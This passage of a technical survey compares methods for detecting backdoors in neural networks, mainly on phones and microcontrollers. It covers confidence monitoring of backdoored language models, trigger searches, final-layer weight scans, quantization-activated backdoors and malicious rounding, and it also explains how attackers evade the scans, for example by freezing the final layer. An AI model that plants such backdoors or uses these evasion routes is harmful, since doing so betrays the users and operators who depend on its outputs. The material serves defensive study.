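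| Pictures | Trigger | Forward pass | Feature test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White square | 1.5 ms | 2.7 ms | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | White square | 1.6 ms | 3.4 ms | 0.99 |
| Faces | Square | 7.1 ms | 40.2 ms | 1.00 |
| Faces | Watermark | 7.8 ms | 40.6 ms | 0.71 |

Another test, which compares features from several layers, took more than 25 times as long as the forward pass on the face models. Jin and colleagues conclude that their tests suit devices with a lot of computing power. The device also has to store the features of many clean inputs for comparison.

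Some single-pass tests are faster than STRIP on a GPU. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes one, called Beatrix, that measures how strongly the model's features occur together and compares the result with statistics from clean samples. Beatrix computes these statistics in advance, so little work remains when an input arrives. On an RTX 3090, it was much faster than STRIP, which took 0.04 seconds per traffic sign.

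### Watching a language model's confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A test can read these probabilities while the model writes. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored models assigned an extremely high probability to every token of an attacker's fixed sentence, a pattern they call "sequence lock". In ordinary text, the probabilities regularly drop where several continuations are plausible.

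Repetition during training explains the difference. Suppose an attacker alters 10% of 10,000 training examples so that they all end in the same sentence. If training goes through the data three times, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds 10, ConfGuard stops the answer and raises an alarm. It needs only the probability of the most likely token, so black-box access is enough if the app or service returns it.

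Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, using five kinds of trigger. In the main experiments, the attacker's sentence was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Across models and datasets, average detection rates ranged from 94.1% to 99.8%, and average false alarm rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. On ordinary chat, ConfGuard flagged about 4% to 6% of clean answers, which the user would then lose.

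Some results were much worse than the averages. With a different target sentence, which recommends a website, the false alarm rate reached 60.1% for one model on a set of multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model had seen similar questions in training, which would make it unusually confident about clean answers. Other predictable text, such as standard legal phrases or boilerplate code, could cause the same problem. The experiments also stopped each answer after 50 tokens, and longer answers give more opportunities for a false alarm.

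An attacker may be able to avoid sequence lock by altering fewer training examples. On the multiple-choice questions, ConfGuard's detection rate was low when the attacker had altered only a small share of the examples, and approached 100% when the share was about 15%. ConfGuard could also miss a target of ten tokens or fewer, because the count might never exceed 10. There is also no reason to expect a locked sequence from a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, since the answers vary.

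ConfGuard adds almost nothing to the running time. An answer took 5.44 seconds on average with ConfGuard, 5.42 seconds without it, and 13.12 seconds with CleanGen, a defence that uses a second language model. Wang and colleagues measured this on a large GPU, where the model occupied about 32.7 GB of memory with or without ConfGuard, four times the total memory of a Galaxy S24. The extra work, one comparison and a counter for each token, would be negligible on a phone too. These experiments do not show whether the detection rates hold for the smaller models that phones can run.

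### Reading a chip's power use

The power a chip draws depends partly on the numbers it is processing, so unusual activity inside a model can leave traces in the power supply. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses these traces to test inputs on microcontrollers without access to the model's weights or activations. The paper evaluates the method only on adversarial examples, so whether it detects backdoor triggers is unknown.

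The owner puts a small resistor in the chip's supply line and records the voltage across it while the model's final layer runs. AdvScan filters out noise and calculates how similar the recording is to a reference recording of a clean input from the predicted class. It then compares this similarity with the similarities for about 100 other clean inputs from that class, and flags the input if the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

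Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan with three models on two microcontrollers, one of them with a Cortex-M4. In 318,400 tests on clean and adversarial inputs, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. The calculation took about 1.65 milliseconds on the chip after a forward pass of 0.96 milliseconds, so each input took 2.7 times as long. Most of the added time does not depend on the size of the model, so it would add only about 1% for the benchmark classifier, which needs 173 milliseconds per pass. One recording takes 10 KB of memory.

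The absence of false alarms is hard to reconcile with the paper's statistical test. As written, the formula checks whether a new input matches the average of the clean ones, and it becomes stricter as clean recordings are added. With 100 recordings and the paper's threshold, it would flag any input more than about half a standard deviation from the average, and so would flag well over half of all clean inputs. Paul and Zuzak must have calculated something slightly different, so anyone who rebuilds AdvScan should check its false alarm rate on their own clean inputs.

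The method may work for backdoors, since it needs recordings only of clean inputs, which the owner of a backdoored model can make. The study that Paul and Zuzak cite for the link between attacks and abnormal activations is also about backdoors. Jin and colleagues found that tests based on a model's inner activity worked for both backdoors and adversarial examples, whereas tests that alter the input usually worked only for adversarial examples. However, their watermark result shows that triggered inputs can have features close to those of clean ones, and power recordings are much noisier than the features themselves. Testing the method on backdoors would require little new equipment, since Paul and Zuzak's boards could run a backdoored model.

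AdvScan also requires more from the owner than a software test does. The owner needs access to the chip's power supply line, about 100 clean recordings for each class, and new recordings whenever the model or the chip changes. Ageing can also shift a chip's power use, so the owner may have to repeat the recordings from time to time. This is feasible for a company that builds sensors but hardly for a phone owner.

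Power measurements have detected backdoored models in one setting. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) recorded the power a microcontroller drew while running a clean model on a fixed input, then recorded it again for backdoored versions of the model on the same input. With five recordings per check, Michscan flagged all 400 backdoored versions of four models and raised no false alarms. With three, it missed many of them and often flagged the clean model. Like MMGuard's fingerprint check, Michscan detects later changes to the model but misses a backdoor that was there from the start.

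## Can the model file be checked once, before it is used?

An owner with the model file can scan it before running the model. The best-known method tries to reconstruct the trigger, which takes a lot of GPU time. Newer methods examine little more than the final layer and finish in milliseconds, but calibrating them first requires training hundreds of reference models.

### Searching for the trigger

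In a backdoored traffic-sign model, a trigger of a few yellow pixels makes the model classify any sign as a speed limit, while getting it to classify every sign as a warning sign would take much larger changes. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) therefore searches for the smallest change that moves clean pictures into each class, and checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change.

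A candidate trigger consists of a pattern r, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely replaced). Applied to a picture x, it produces

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × r

For each class t, the method uses gradients to find the m and r that minimise, over a set of clean pictures,

loss(t, F(x′)) + λ × |m|

The loss is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to class t. The sum of the mask values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances keeping the loss small against keeping the mask small, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate works on more than 99% of the pictures.

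The result is one trigger size per class. Suppose the sizes for five classes are 16, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The median is 70, the distances from it are 54, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median distance is 10. The anomaly index of the smallest trigger is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, which is 54 / (1.4826 × 10) = 3.6. A trigger with an index above 2 counts as an outlier, so the method flags the model and identifies the first class as the target.

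Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models, whose triggers were all patches or watermarks, and on clean versions of the same models. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. For the traffic-sign model, the search also found a trigger in the right place and almost the right size, 14.7 pixels instead of 16.

The outlier rule needs several classes. With only two, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both sizes are equally far from it and the index is always 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out that the method therefore passes every two-class model as clean. This makes the method unsuitable for a door lock whose model only distinguishes "resident" from "stranger".

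### Why the search takes days

The search runs separately for each class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. Each step needs a forward pass and a gradient computation over a batch of images. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on a Titan X GPU, or 5.2 hours in total. They report up to 17 days for larger models.

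*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of more than 8 days for a model with 250 classes, a figure from Ma and colleagues (2024). That is about 46 minutes per class, nearly 200 times as long as for the face model, so the size of the model and its pictures matters as much as the number of classes.

Stopping the search early for less suspicious classes saves much of this time. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the classes settles after about ten rounds. They then completed the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random others, which cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) describes a later method that also concentrates on the most suspicious classes and took about 9 minutes for a CIFAR-10 model. These times are acceptable for someone checking one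 model on a GPU but too long for a platform that receives thousands of uploads. A microcontroller can't run the search at all because it can't compute gradients.

The search also works poorly for triggers that aren't patches. Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,200 models with many kinds of backdoor. Their results for the four image collections imply that it caught 58%, although they print a total of 45%, which doesn't match those results. Neural Cleanse also flagged 14% of clean models.

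### Why a backdoor can mark the final layer

The final layer receives a list of features f(x) from the rest of the network and gives each class i the score wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the class's list of weights and the bias bᵢ is a fixed number. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

A trigger changes the features from f(x) to f(x) + δ. For the attack to succeed, the target class t has to beat every other class j by some margin c:

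(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ c

The first term comes from the picture without the trigger. For a stop sign, with "speed limit" as t and "stop" as j, it is negative, say −8. If the margin is 2, the other two terms must add up to at least 10. Training can achieve this by giving the target class larger weights in the direction of δ, a larger bias, or both, and either change would show up in the final layer's parameters.

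The inequality can also hold without such a mark. The earlier layers could produce a δ large enough, and well enough aligned with the final layer's existing weights, that those weights don't need to change. Whether a final-layer scan works therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model.

### Trojan signatures

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), the five researchers who built CLEANN, were the first to turn this into a scan that needs very little computation. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, they explain why ordinary poisoned training should raise the target's weights. When a training picture is labelled i, the update adds a multiple of the picture's features to wᵢ and subtracts multiples of them from the weights of the other classes. In most image models these features are never negative. A normal class gets such additions only from its own pictures, but the target class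 also gets them from triggered pictures of every other class, so its average weight should end up unusually high.

The scan computes the average weight of each class and then

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

If the largest average in a model with eight classes is 0.030, the next 0.013 and the smallest 0.008, Q is 0.017 / 0.022 = 0.77. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. The computation takes a few additions per weight and needs no data. With two classes, Q is always 1, so this scan doesn't work for the door lock either.

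Fields and colleagues tested the scan on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI, a US government research programme that publishes such collections. When the triggers were small coloured polygons, it missed 2% of backdoored models with a 3.8% false alarm rate. Photo filters, which change the whole picture, were harder to detect. The paper's text reports 2% misses at a 9% false alarm rate, but its results table lists 16.3% misses at that rate. The scan also failed on a model that estimates people's ages, because the attack raised the target's average weight from such a low starting point that it still didn't stand out.

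Other researchers have had less success with the method. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour examined nine backdoored models that check program code and found no signature in any of them (*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, 2024). Yu and colleagues reran the scan on their 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image models. It caught 64% of the backdoored models and flagged 11% of the clean ones, even with a threshold fitted to each combination of architecture and image collection. It did very well on the GoogLeNet architecture but failed on others.

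### DFBScanner: many statistics instead of one

Yu and colleagues found that the mark takes different forms. In one model the target had the largest bias and ordinary weights. In others the average weight was normal, but the distribution had an unusually long lower tail. Their scan, DFBScanner, therefore combines many statistics:

1. It reads the weights and biases of the final layer.
2. It computes a set of indicators for each class, such as the average weight, the spread of the weights, the bias, and how much the class's weights resemble those of other classes. There are 62 possible indicators, many of which measure how far a class deviates from the rest. Yu and colleagues choose a subset for each combination of architecture and image collection.
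3. It averages the indicators into one score per class.
4. It compares this list of scores with the average list from clean models of the same kind. If the two are not similar enough, it flags the model.
5. It names the class with the highest score as the target.

In its headline result, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and raised false alarms on 2 of 210 clean ones (0.95%). On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoored models but raised 16 false alarms (4.19%). The smaller set was drawn from the larger one, so the other 172 clean models must have produced 14 of the 16 false alarms, and 4.19% is the safer rate to plan with.

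The scan took about 1 millisecond per model on an Intel i9 desktop processor and 4.84 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5. The desktop time excludes loading the file, which may well take longer than the scan. A version that used all 62 indicators averaged 0.7 seconds on the desktop, which would still be fast enough for a one-off check. Its detection rate was about a percentage point lower.

There seems to be no version for microcontrollers, but the scan would need little computation, since a final layer with 64 features and ten classes contains only 650 numbers. Because the scan is quick, a device could also repeat it between uses to detect changes an attacker makes to the weights in memory. DFBScanner detected all 40 backdoors that Yu and colleagues planted this way. A fingerprint of the weights would also detect such changes, without needing reference models.

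DFBScanner is weakest on small networks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 100% of backdoored ResNet-18 models, but 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for CNN6, a simple network with six convolutional layers. When Yu and colleagues varied the size, colour and position of a patch trigger, it caught only 8 of 32 CNN6 models. They suggest that these networks spread the backdoor's mark over several layers at the end, while the scan reads only one of them. On traffic signs, which have 43 classes, the detection rate for CNN6 was 98.6%.

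### HTell: feeding random features to the final layer

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, test how the end of the network behaves instead of analysing its weights. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class. Features chosen at random should therefore land in that region unusually often. Their scan, HTell, works as follows:

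1. It runs 32 pictures of random noise through the network to see what range the features cover, and whether they can be negative.
2. It generates random features with a similar range and feeds them directly to the head, skipping the rest of the network.
3. It averages the resulting probabilities for each class.
4. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, it flags the model and names that class as the target.

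In one experiment with ten classes, the threshold was 0.179, compared with the 0.10 each class would get from an even split. With 43 classes, the threshold was 0.081, compared with 0.023 for an even split.

HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones (nine models). It took 12.69 milliseconds on an RTX 3090 GPU (the figure usually quoted), 14.47 on the i9 and 83.24 on the Raspberry Pi 5, so a device without a GPU can run it easily. It also seems to work better on small networks. It missed 18 of the 700 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and 100 of the 700 were CNN6 models, so it caught at least 82% of the CNN6 models.

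HTell depends on using the right kind of random features. When Yu and colleagues used the wrong kind for EfficientNet, detection fell from 96.8% to 62.5%. If an attack gives each class its own target or leaves the labels of the training pictures unchanged, there may be no single class that stands out, so HTell has to compare the whole list of averages with that of clean models, as DFBScanner does. For attacks that left the labels unchanged, this comparison caught 86 of 88 backdoored models but also flagged 3 of 30 clean ones.

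### An attacker who freezes the final layer

The inequality leaves a loophole in both scans. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its final layer, and train the backdoor into the earlier layers only. Yu and colleagues tried this and a milder attack that penalises differences between the classes' weights and biases during training.

| Scan | Pictures | Detected, differences penalised | Detected, final layer frozen |
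|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 11.7% |
| DFBScanner | GTSRB | 56.7% | 2.5% |
| HTell | CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 10.7% |
| HTell | GTSRB | 38.6% | 5.0% |

DFBScanner argues that freezing has a drawback for the attacker, because in its experiments clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9. In the HTell experiments, however, the same attack lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point and slightly raised the success rate. An attacker who knows about these scans can therefore evade them with almost no loss of clean accuracy or attack success.

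Moving HTell's random features one block further back in the network raised detection of the frozen models to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB. An attacker could then freeze that block too, which Yu and colleagues did not test. Each further block would leave the attacker less of the network to hide the backdoor in, but would also slow the scan.

Nobody outside the group seems to have tested either scan yet. The two papers share most of their authors and their image collections, and they use nearly the same training settings, with 10% of the training data poisoned by default. HTell's results therefore don't independently confirm DFBScanner's. The code for DFBScanner is public, which should make outside tests easy. In the version EboYu published as *DFBScanner*, the user specifies the dataset, the architecture and a stored configuration for each run. An owner whose model has an unusual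 architecture, or who doesn't know its training data, has no matching configuration.

### What reference models cost

DFBScanner and HTell need no pictures, but they do need data from other models. To choose indicators and thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models for DFBScanner, and 85 clean and 485 backdoored ones for HTell. If each model takes an hour to train on one GPU, the training takes about six weeks for DFBScanner and more than three for HTell. Someone has to do this only once for each kind of model and can then share the settings, but the owner of a small device is unlikely to do it.

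A collection of similar models can replace the reference set. Yu and colleagues mixed one to three backdoored models into each group of 11 to 25 clean ones with the same architecture and training data, and had DFBScanner flag those whose scores differed most from the rest. Over three experiments, it caught 104 of 108 backdoored models, with at most one false alarm among 382 clean models in each. This would suit a platform that hosts many versions of the same model, but it doesn't help an owner with a single file.

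The TrojAI competitions provide more independent evidence that weights can reveal a backdoor, because the organisers keep the test models private. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) entered a simple method, described in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They collect labelled clean and backdoored models with the same architecture, pick the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups, and train a linear classifier on them. If all the models started from the same pre-trained network, they first subtract its weights, which leaves only what later training changed. If the models started from random weights, they sort the weights within each part of the network, because the order of the units is then arbitrary.

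In five of six rounds, covering pictures, text and game-playing models, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. In the other round, where the organisers had used different data and triggers for the test models than for the training models, it was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The best competing entry in that round scored 0.93, and the only approach that did well was a form of trigger search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has a section on detectors that fit their reference models too closely, which were a general concern in the programme.

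The method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture, and the rounds supplied between 120 and 288 in total. A real attacker's model may not resemble any of these, so the failed round is probably closer to an owner's situation than the other five.

### A scan without reference weights

*ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) looks for an enlarged target region across the whole network. It adds strong random noise to the values in every layer, runs many random inputs, and counts how often the model predicts each class. The noise overwhelms the input, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the model. A clean model's predictions are spread over several classes, while nearly all of a backdoored model's predictions are the target class.

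Their "benign score" is close to 0 if one class wins almost every time and higher if the wins are spread out. Clean models averaged 0.31 to 0.58, depending on the image collection, and backdoored models averaged below 0.10 for all five attacks. Ren and Li report 100% detection with a threshold between the two. They give no separate false alarm rate or running times, and they did not test an attacker who knows the method. The scan uses only forward passes, and even a hundred of them would take the Cortex-M4 about 17 seconds, plus the time to generate the noise. The owner would need software that can add noise inside the network, which standard phone and microcontroller software doesn't offer.

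ProP also works less well on smaller networks. On traffic signs, backdoored models with nine convolutional layers scored 0.003, but those with six scored 0.253, not far below the 0.305 of clean CIFAR-100 models. Ren and Li think the target class can take up so much room only in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

By contrast, Huster and colleagues suspect that small models are easier to check with their own method. They argue that a large network has spare capacity where a backdoor can go unnoticed, while adding one to a small network changes it visibly. In one of the text rounds, their classifier did better on the simpler models. Both claims could be true, because they concern different signals. For final-layer scans, the CNN6 results suggest that small models are harder to check, at least when they have few classes.

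### Most alarms may be false

If backdoored models are rare, most alarms will be false even at DFBScanner's low error rates. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and an owner scans 1,000 models with DFBScanner. At the headline rates, the scan flags the backdoored model with a probability of 0.97, and it flags 999 × 0.0095 = 9.5 clean ones. The share of correct alarms is

0.97 / (0.97 + 9.5) = 9%

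With the false alarm rate from the full collection, it is only 2%. The table gives the share of correct alarms for other assumptions.

| Backdoored models | DFBScanner, 0.95% false alarms | DFBScanner, 4.19% false alarms | HTell, 2.11% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 72% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 19% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% | 4% |

Nobody knows which row applies to real app stores and model collections. An owner with several models to choose from can reject a flagged one, since a false alarm does little harm. An owner who has paid for a custom model, or who wants to accuse the supplier, needs better evidence.

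A slower scan, Neural Cleanse, can recheck the models that DFBScanner flags. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured, running Neural Cleanse on 1,000 traffic-sign models would take about 51 days, while running it only on the ten or so that DFBScanner flags would take about 13 hours. If the two scans' errors are unrelated, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 9% to roughly 30%. But Neural Cleanse missed 46% of backdoored traffic-sign models, so the owner would also clear nearly half of the backdoored models that DFBScanner had flagged.

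Passing the scan is more informative than failing it, provided the attacker used a method like those in the benchmark. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the rate among models that pass DFBScanner is about 1 in 35,000. If attackers freeze the final layer, the rate is still about 1 in 1,060, so a pass barely lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

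Better scans may catch frozen layers and unusual triggers, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell backdoored models from models produced by the honest training procedure. The definition has separate versions for black-box and white-box access.

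The black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a small circuit to the network. The circuit treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the output if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit, so an owner who opens the model file might notice it.

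Their white-box construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never changes, so only the output layer learns from data. The attacker follows this procedure but tampers with the random numbers. The weights still look random, but they contain a secret direction that lets the attacker flip the model's answer on any input by adding a small secret pattern. Finding the direction would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. For a similar network with a different activation function, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data (sparse PCA).

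Neither kind of network resembles the image classifiers on phones, which have many layers and learn all their weights from data. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also says the result is limited to single-layer networks with known random weights, and notes that a later extension to arbitrary networks relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to construct a backdoor that no detector can find, even with unlimited computing power.

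These proofs mean that no scan can certify an arbitrary model as clean. They are consistent with the high detection rates above, which are for backdoors that attackers made by ordinary means, mostly by poisoning the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning usually leaves traces.

An owner can still try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger's change to the input, the trigger stops working, even if the backdoor is undetectable. Like the run-time tests, this takes several forward passes per input. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a stronger trigger, and raising the noise to match makes the model less accurate on clean inputs.

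## Do the tests hold for the compressed model and the chip the device actually uses?

Researchers usually test backdoor detectors on full-precision models, which store each weight as a 32-bit number. Small devices mostly run quantized versions, often with 8-bit weights. Ordinary backdoors still work after this compression, but some of the tests stop working. Attackers can also build a backdoor that becomes active only after quantization, so testing the full-precision model doesn't reveal it.

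### What rounding does to a weight

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27. Eight-bit quantization uses steps of 1.27 / 127 = 0.01 and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. A weight of 0.1234 is 12.34 steps, so the file stores 12 and the device calculates with 0.12. The error is 0.0034, and for any weight it is at most half a step. With 4 bits, the step grows to 1.27 / 7, or about 0.18, and the same weight rounds to one step, or 0.18.

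With a step size of about 0.01, weights of 0.116 and 0.124 both round to 12 steps. Two full-precision models can therefore behave differently and still produce the same 8-bit file. Many small devices also round the values that pass from one layer to the next, which affects tests that need gradients.

### Ordinary backdoors after quantization

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, checked whether five defences still detect a backdoor after quantization. They trained two ResNet-18 models, one on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, with a 3-by-3-pixel white square as the trigger. The defences were Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger; STRIP; Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which look for a separate group of poisoned pictures in the model's features; and Fine-Pruning, which looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures.

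| Pictures | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected | All missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed | All missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed | All missed |
| GTSRB | Full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected | All missed |
| GTSRB | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed | All missed |
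| GTSRB | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected | All missed |

In Pandey and Ye's experiment, detection fell from 2 of 10 cases at full precision to 0 of 10 at 8 bits, while the backdoor worked as well as before. They conclude that 8-bit quantization neutralises all five defences, but four of the five had already failed at full precision. The experiment therefore shows a loss only for Neural Cleanse, on two models.

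Three of the four other defences probably could not have detected a backdoor, because the published protocol gives each defence the model and a set of clean pictures. STRIP flagged a model if more than 5% of held-out pictures had entropies in the range of the lowest 5% of clean ones. If the held-out pictures are also clean, about 5% of them will fall in that range whether or not the model has a backdoor. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures also need poisoned pictures to detect one. Pandey and Ye suggest that better settings might have helped, but these tests cannot work at any setting without pictures that contain the trigger.

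The Neural Cleanse result may have little to do with rounding. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the search found a trigger of size 215.6 for the target class, against a median of 282.1. That gives an anomaly index of 2.9, above the limit of 2. On the 8-bit model, the reported size was 27.9 for every class. It seems more likely that the searches never moved from their starting point than that, as Pandey and Ye think, rounding created plateaus where they got stuck. Searches for different classes would be unlikely to all get stuck at the same size.

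The software would explain this. According to PyTorch's *Quantization* documentation, quantized layers support only the forward pass, so they provide no gradients. The quantization function that Pandey and Ye used also leaves convolutional layers at full precision, and in ResNet-18 every layer except the last is essentially convolutional. In a PyTorch forum question, *How could I quantize models recursively and load the quantized model*, a user reports that the same function converted only the last layer of a similar network. So the "8-bit" models were probably full precision except for the final layer, which would also explain why their accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. Pandey and Ye have published their code, so someone could check this.

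The 4-bit results fit this explanation. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 4 bits but did the calculations in floating point, which keeps gradients available. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored traffic-sign model despite the much coarser rounding. It missed the CIFAR-10 model, but that model's accuracy had dropped to 52.7%, too low for practical use.

### Restoring the gradients

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *TRGE*, had already attributed the failure of trigger search on quantized models to missing gradients. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The search therefore can't use it to find which changes to a picture would bring that picture closer to a class.

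TRGE estimates the gradient that is missing because of rounding in the quantized model. A standard way to do this is to treat rounding as a smooth ramp when calculating gradients, while still using the rounded values in the forward pass. Xie and colleagues report that their method detects backdoors in quantized models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. An owner can also copy the rounded weights into an ordinary floating-point model, which has gradients. The REOM tool does this kind of conversion for most TFLite models.

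Most of the lightweight tests don't need gradients. STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and ProP only run the model forwards, HTell runs only the last part of the model forwards, and DFBScanner only reads weights. Their thresholds may still need adjusting, because quantization slightly changes the weights and outputs they measure.

Rounding weights to 8 bits should have little effect on scans of the final layer. The trojan-signature scan, for example, compares the average weight of each class, and rounding errors mostly cancel out in these averages. If each class has 64 weights, the largest being 0.5, the typical error in each average is about 0.00014. In the earlier example, the target's average was 0.017 above the next highest, more than a hundred times that error. Rounding to 4 bits raises the typical error to about 0.0026, which could hide a weaker signature.

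STRIP is more sensitive to how the device reports its probabilities. If the device returns them in steps of 1/256, any probability below about 0.2% becomes zero, so a confident prediction can have an entropy of exactly zero even on a clean picture. Some of STRIP's original thresholds were as low as 0.024, so an owner should set the threshold from the quantized model's outputs rather than copy one from the full-precision model.

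### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that standard TFLite conversion can activate a dormant backdoor. They tested three architectures on three image datasets, using a white 6-by-6-pixel square as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate and Neural Cleanse's anomaly index before and after conversion to 8 bits.

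| Pictures | Model | Attack success, full precision | Attack success, 8-bit | Index, full precision | Index, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 1.04% | 99.26% | 1.66 | 2.72 |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.24% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.22% | 99.96% | 56.9 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.81% | 99.35% | 1.07 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.63% | 99.71% | 1.16 | 3.11 |
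| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.50% | 99.78% | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.41% | 98.79% | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 0.25% | 99.84% | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 0.27% | 99.52% | 1.42 | 1.09 |

The few successes at full precision are ordinary mistakes that a clean model also makes. Accuracy on clean pictures did not reveal the backdoor either. The backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet18 model got 93.93% right before conversion and 93.47% after, while a model without a backdoor got 93.44% and 93.39%.

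At full precision, Neural Cleanse passed eight of the nine models as clean and flagged the ninth, but named two classes that were not the target. After conversion, it flagged four of the nine, though the paper's text and its table list different models. Rounding was probably not the main reason for the misses, because Neural Cleanse had also missed some ordinary backdoors in full-precision versions of these models, including the traffic-sign ResNet50.

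STRIP's results changed more clearly. On the full-precision ResNet50 model for CIFAR-10, clean and triggered pictures had similarly high entropies because the trigger had no effect. After conversion, the triggered pictures had low entropies. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern with the other models, but they show the distributions without giving error rates.

Two other scans, ABS and MNTD, failed both before and after conversion. MNTD classifies a model by its raw output scores, which become whole numbers from −128 to 127 in the 8-bit version. So a test that works without gradients can still fail because conversion changes the output format.

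Changing the conversion settings or tool offers little protection. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time with two other TFLite modes and with both versions of PyTorch Mobile's conversion. Google's TFLite team confirmed to Ma and colleagues that adjusting TFLite could not fix the problem, because it comes from rounding in general.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) found similar backdoors, but some were less well hidden. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% at 4 bits. With ten classes, a rate near 10% may reflect chance or pictures that already belong to the target class. A rate of 29% means the trigger has some effect before quantization, and a careful test of the original file might detect it.

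### When the conversion tool is malicious

The attacker can also leave the original model alone and tamper with the software that quantizes it. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that choosing whether to round values up or down is enough to add a backdoor. Testing the original file can't reveal this attack, because that file has no backdoor, not even a dormant one.

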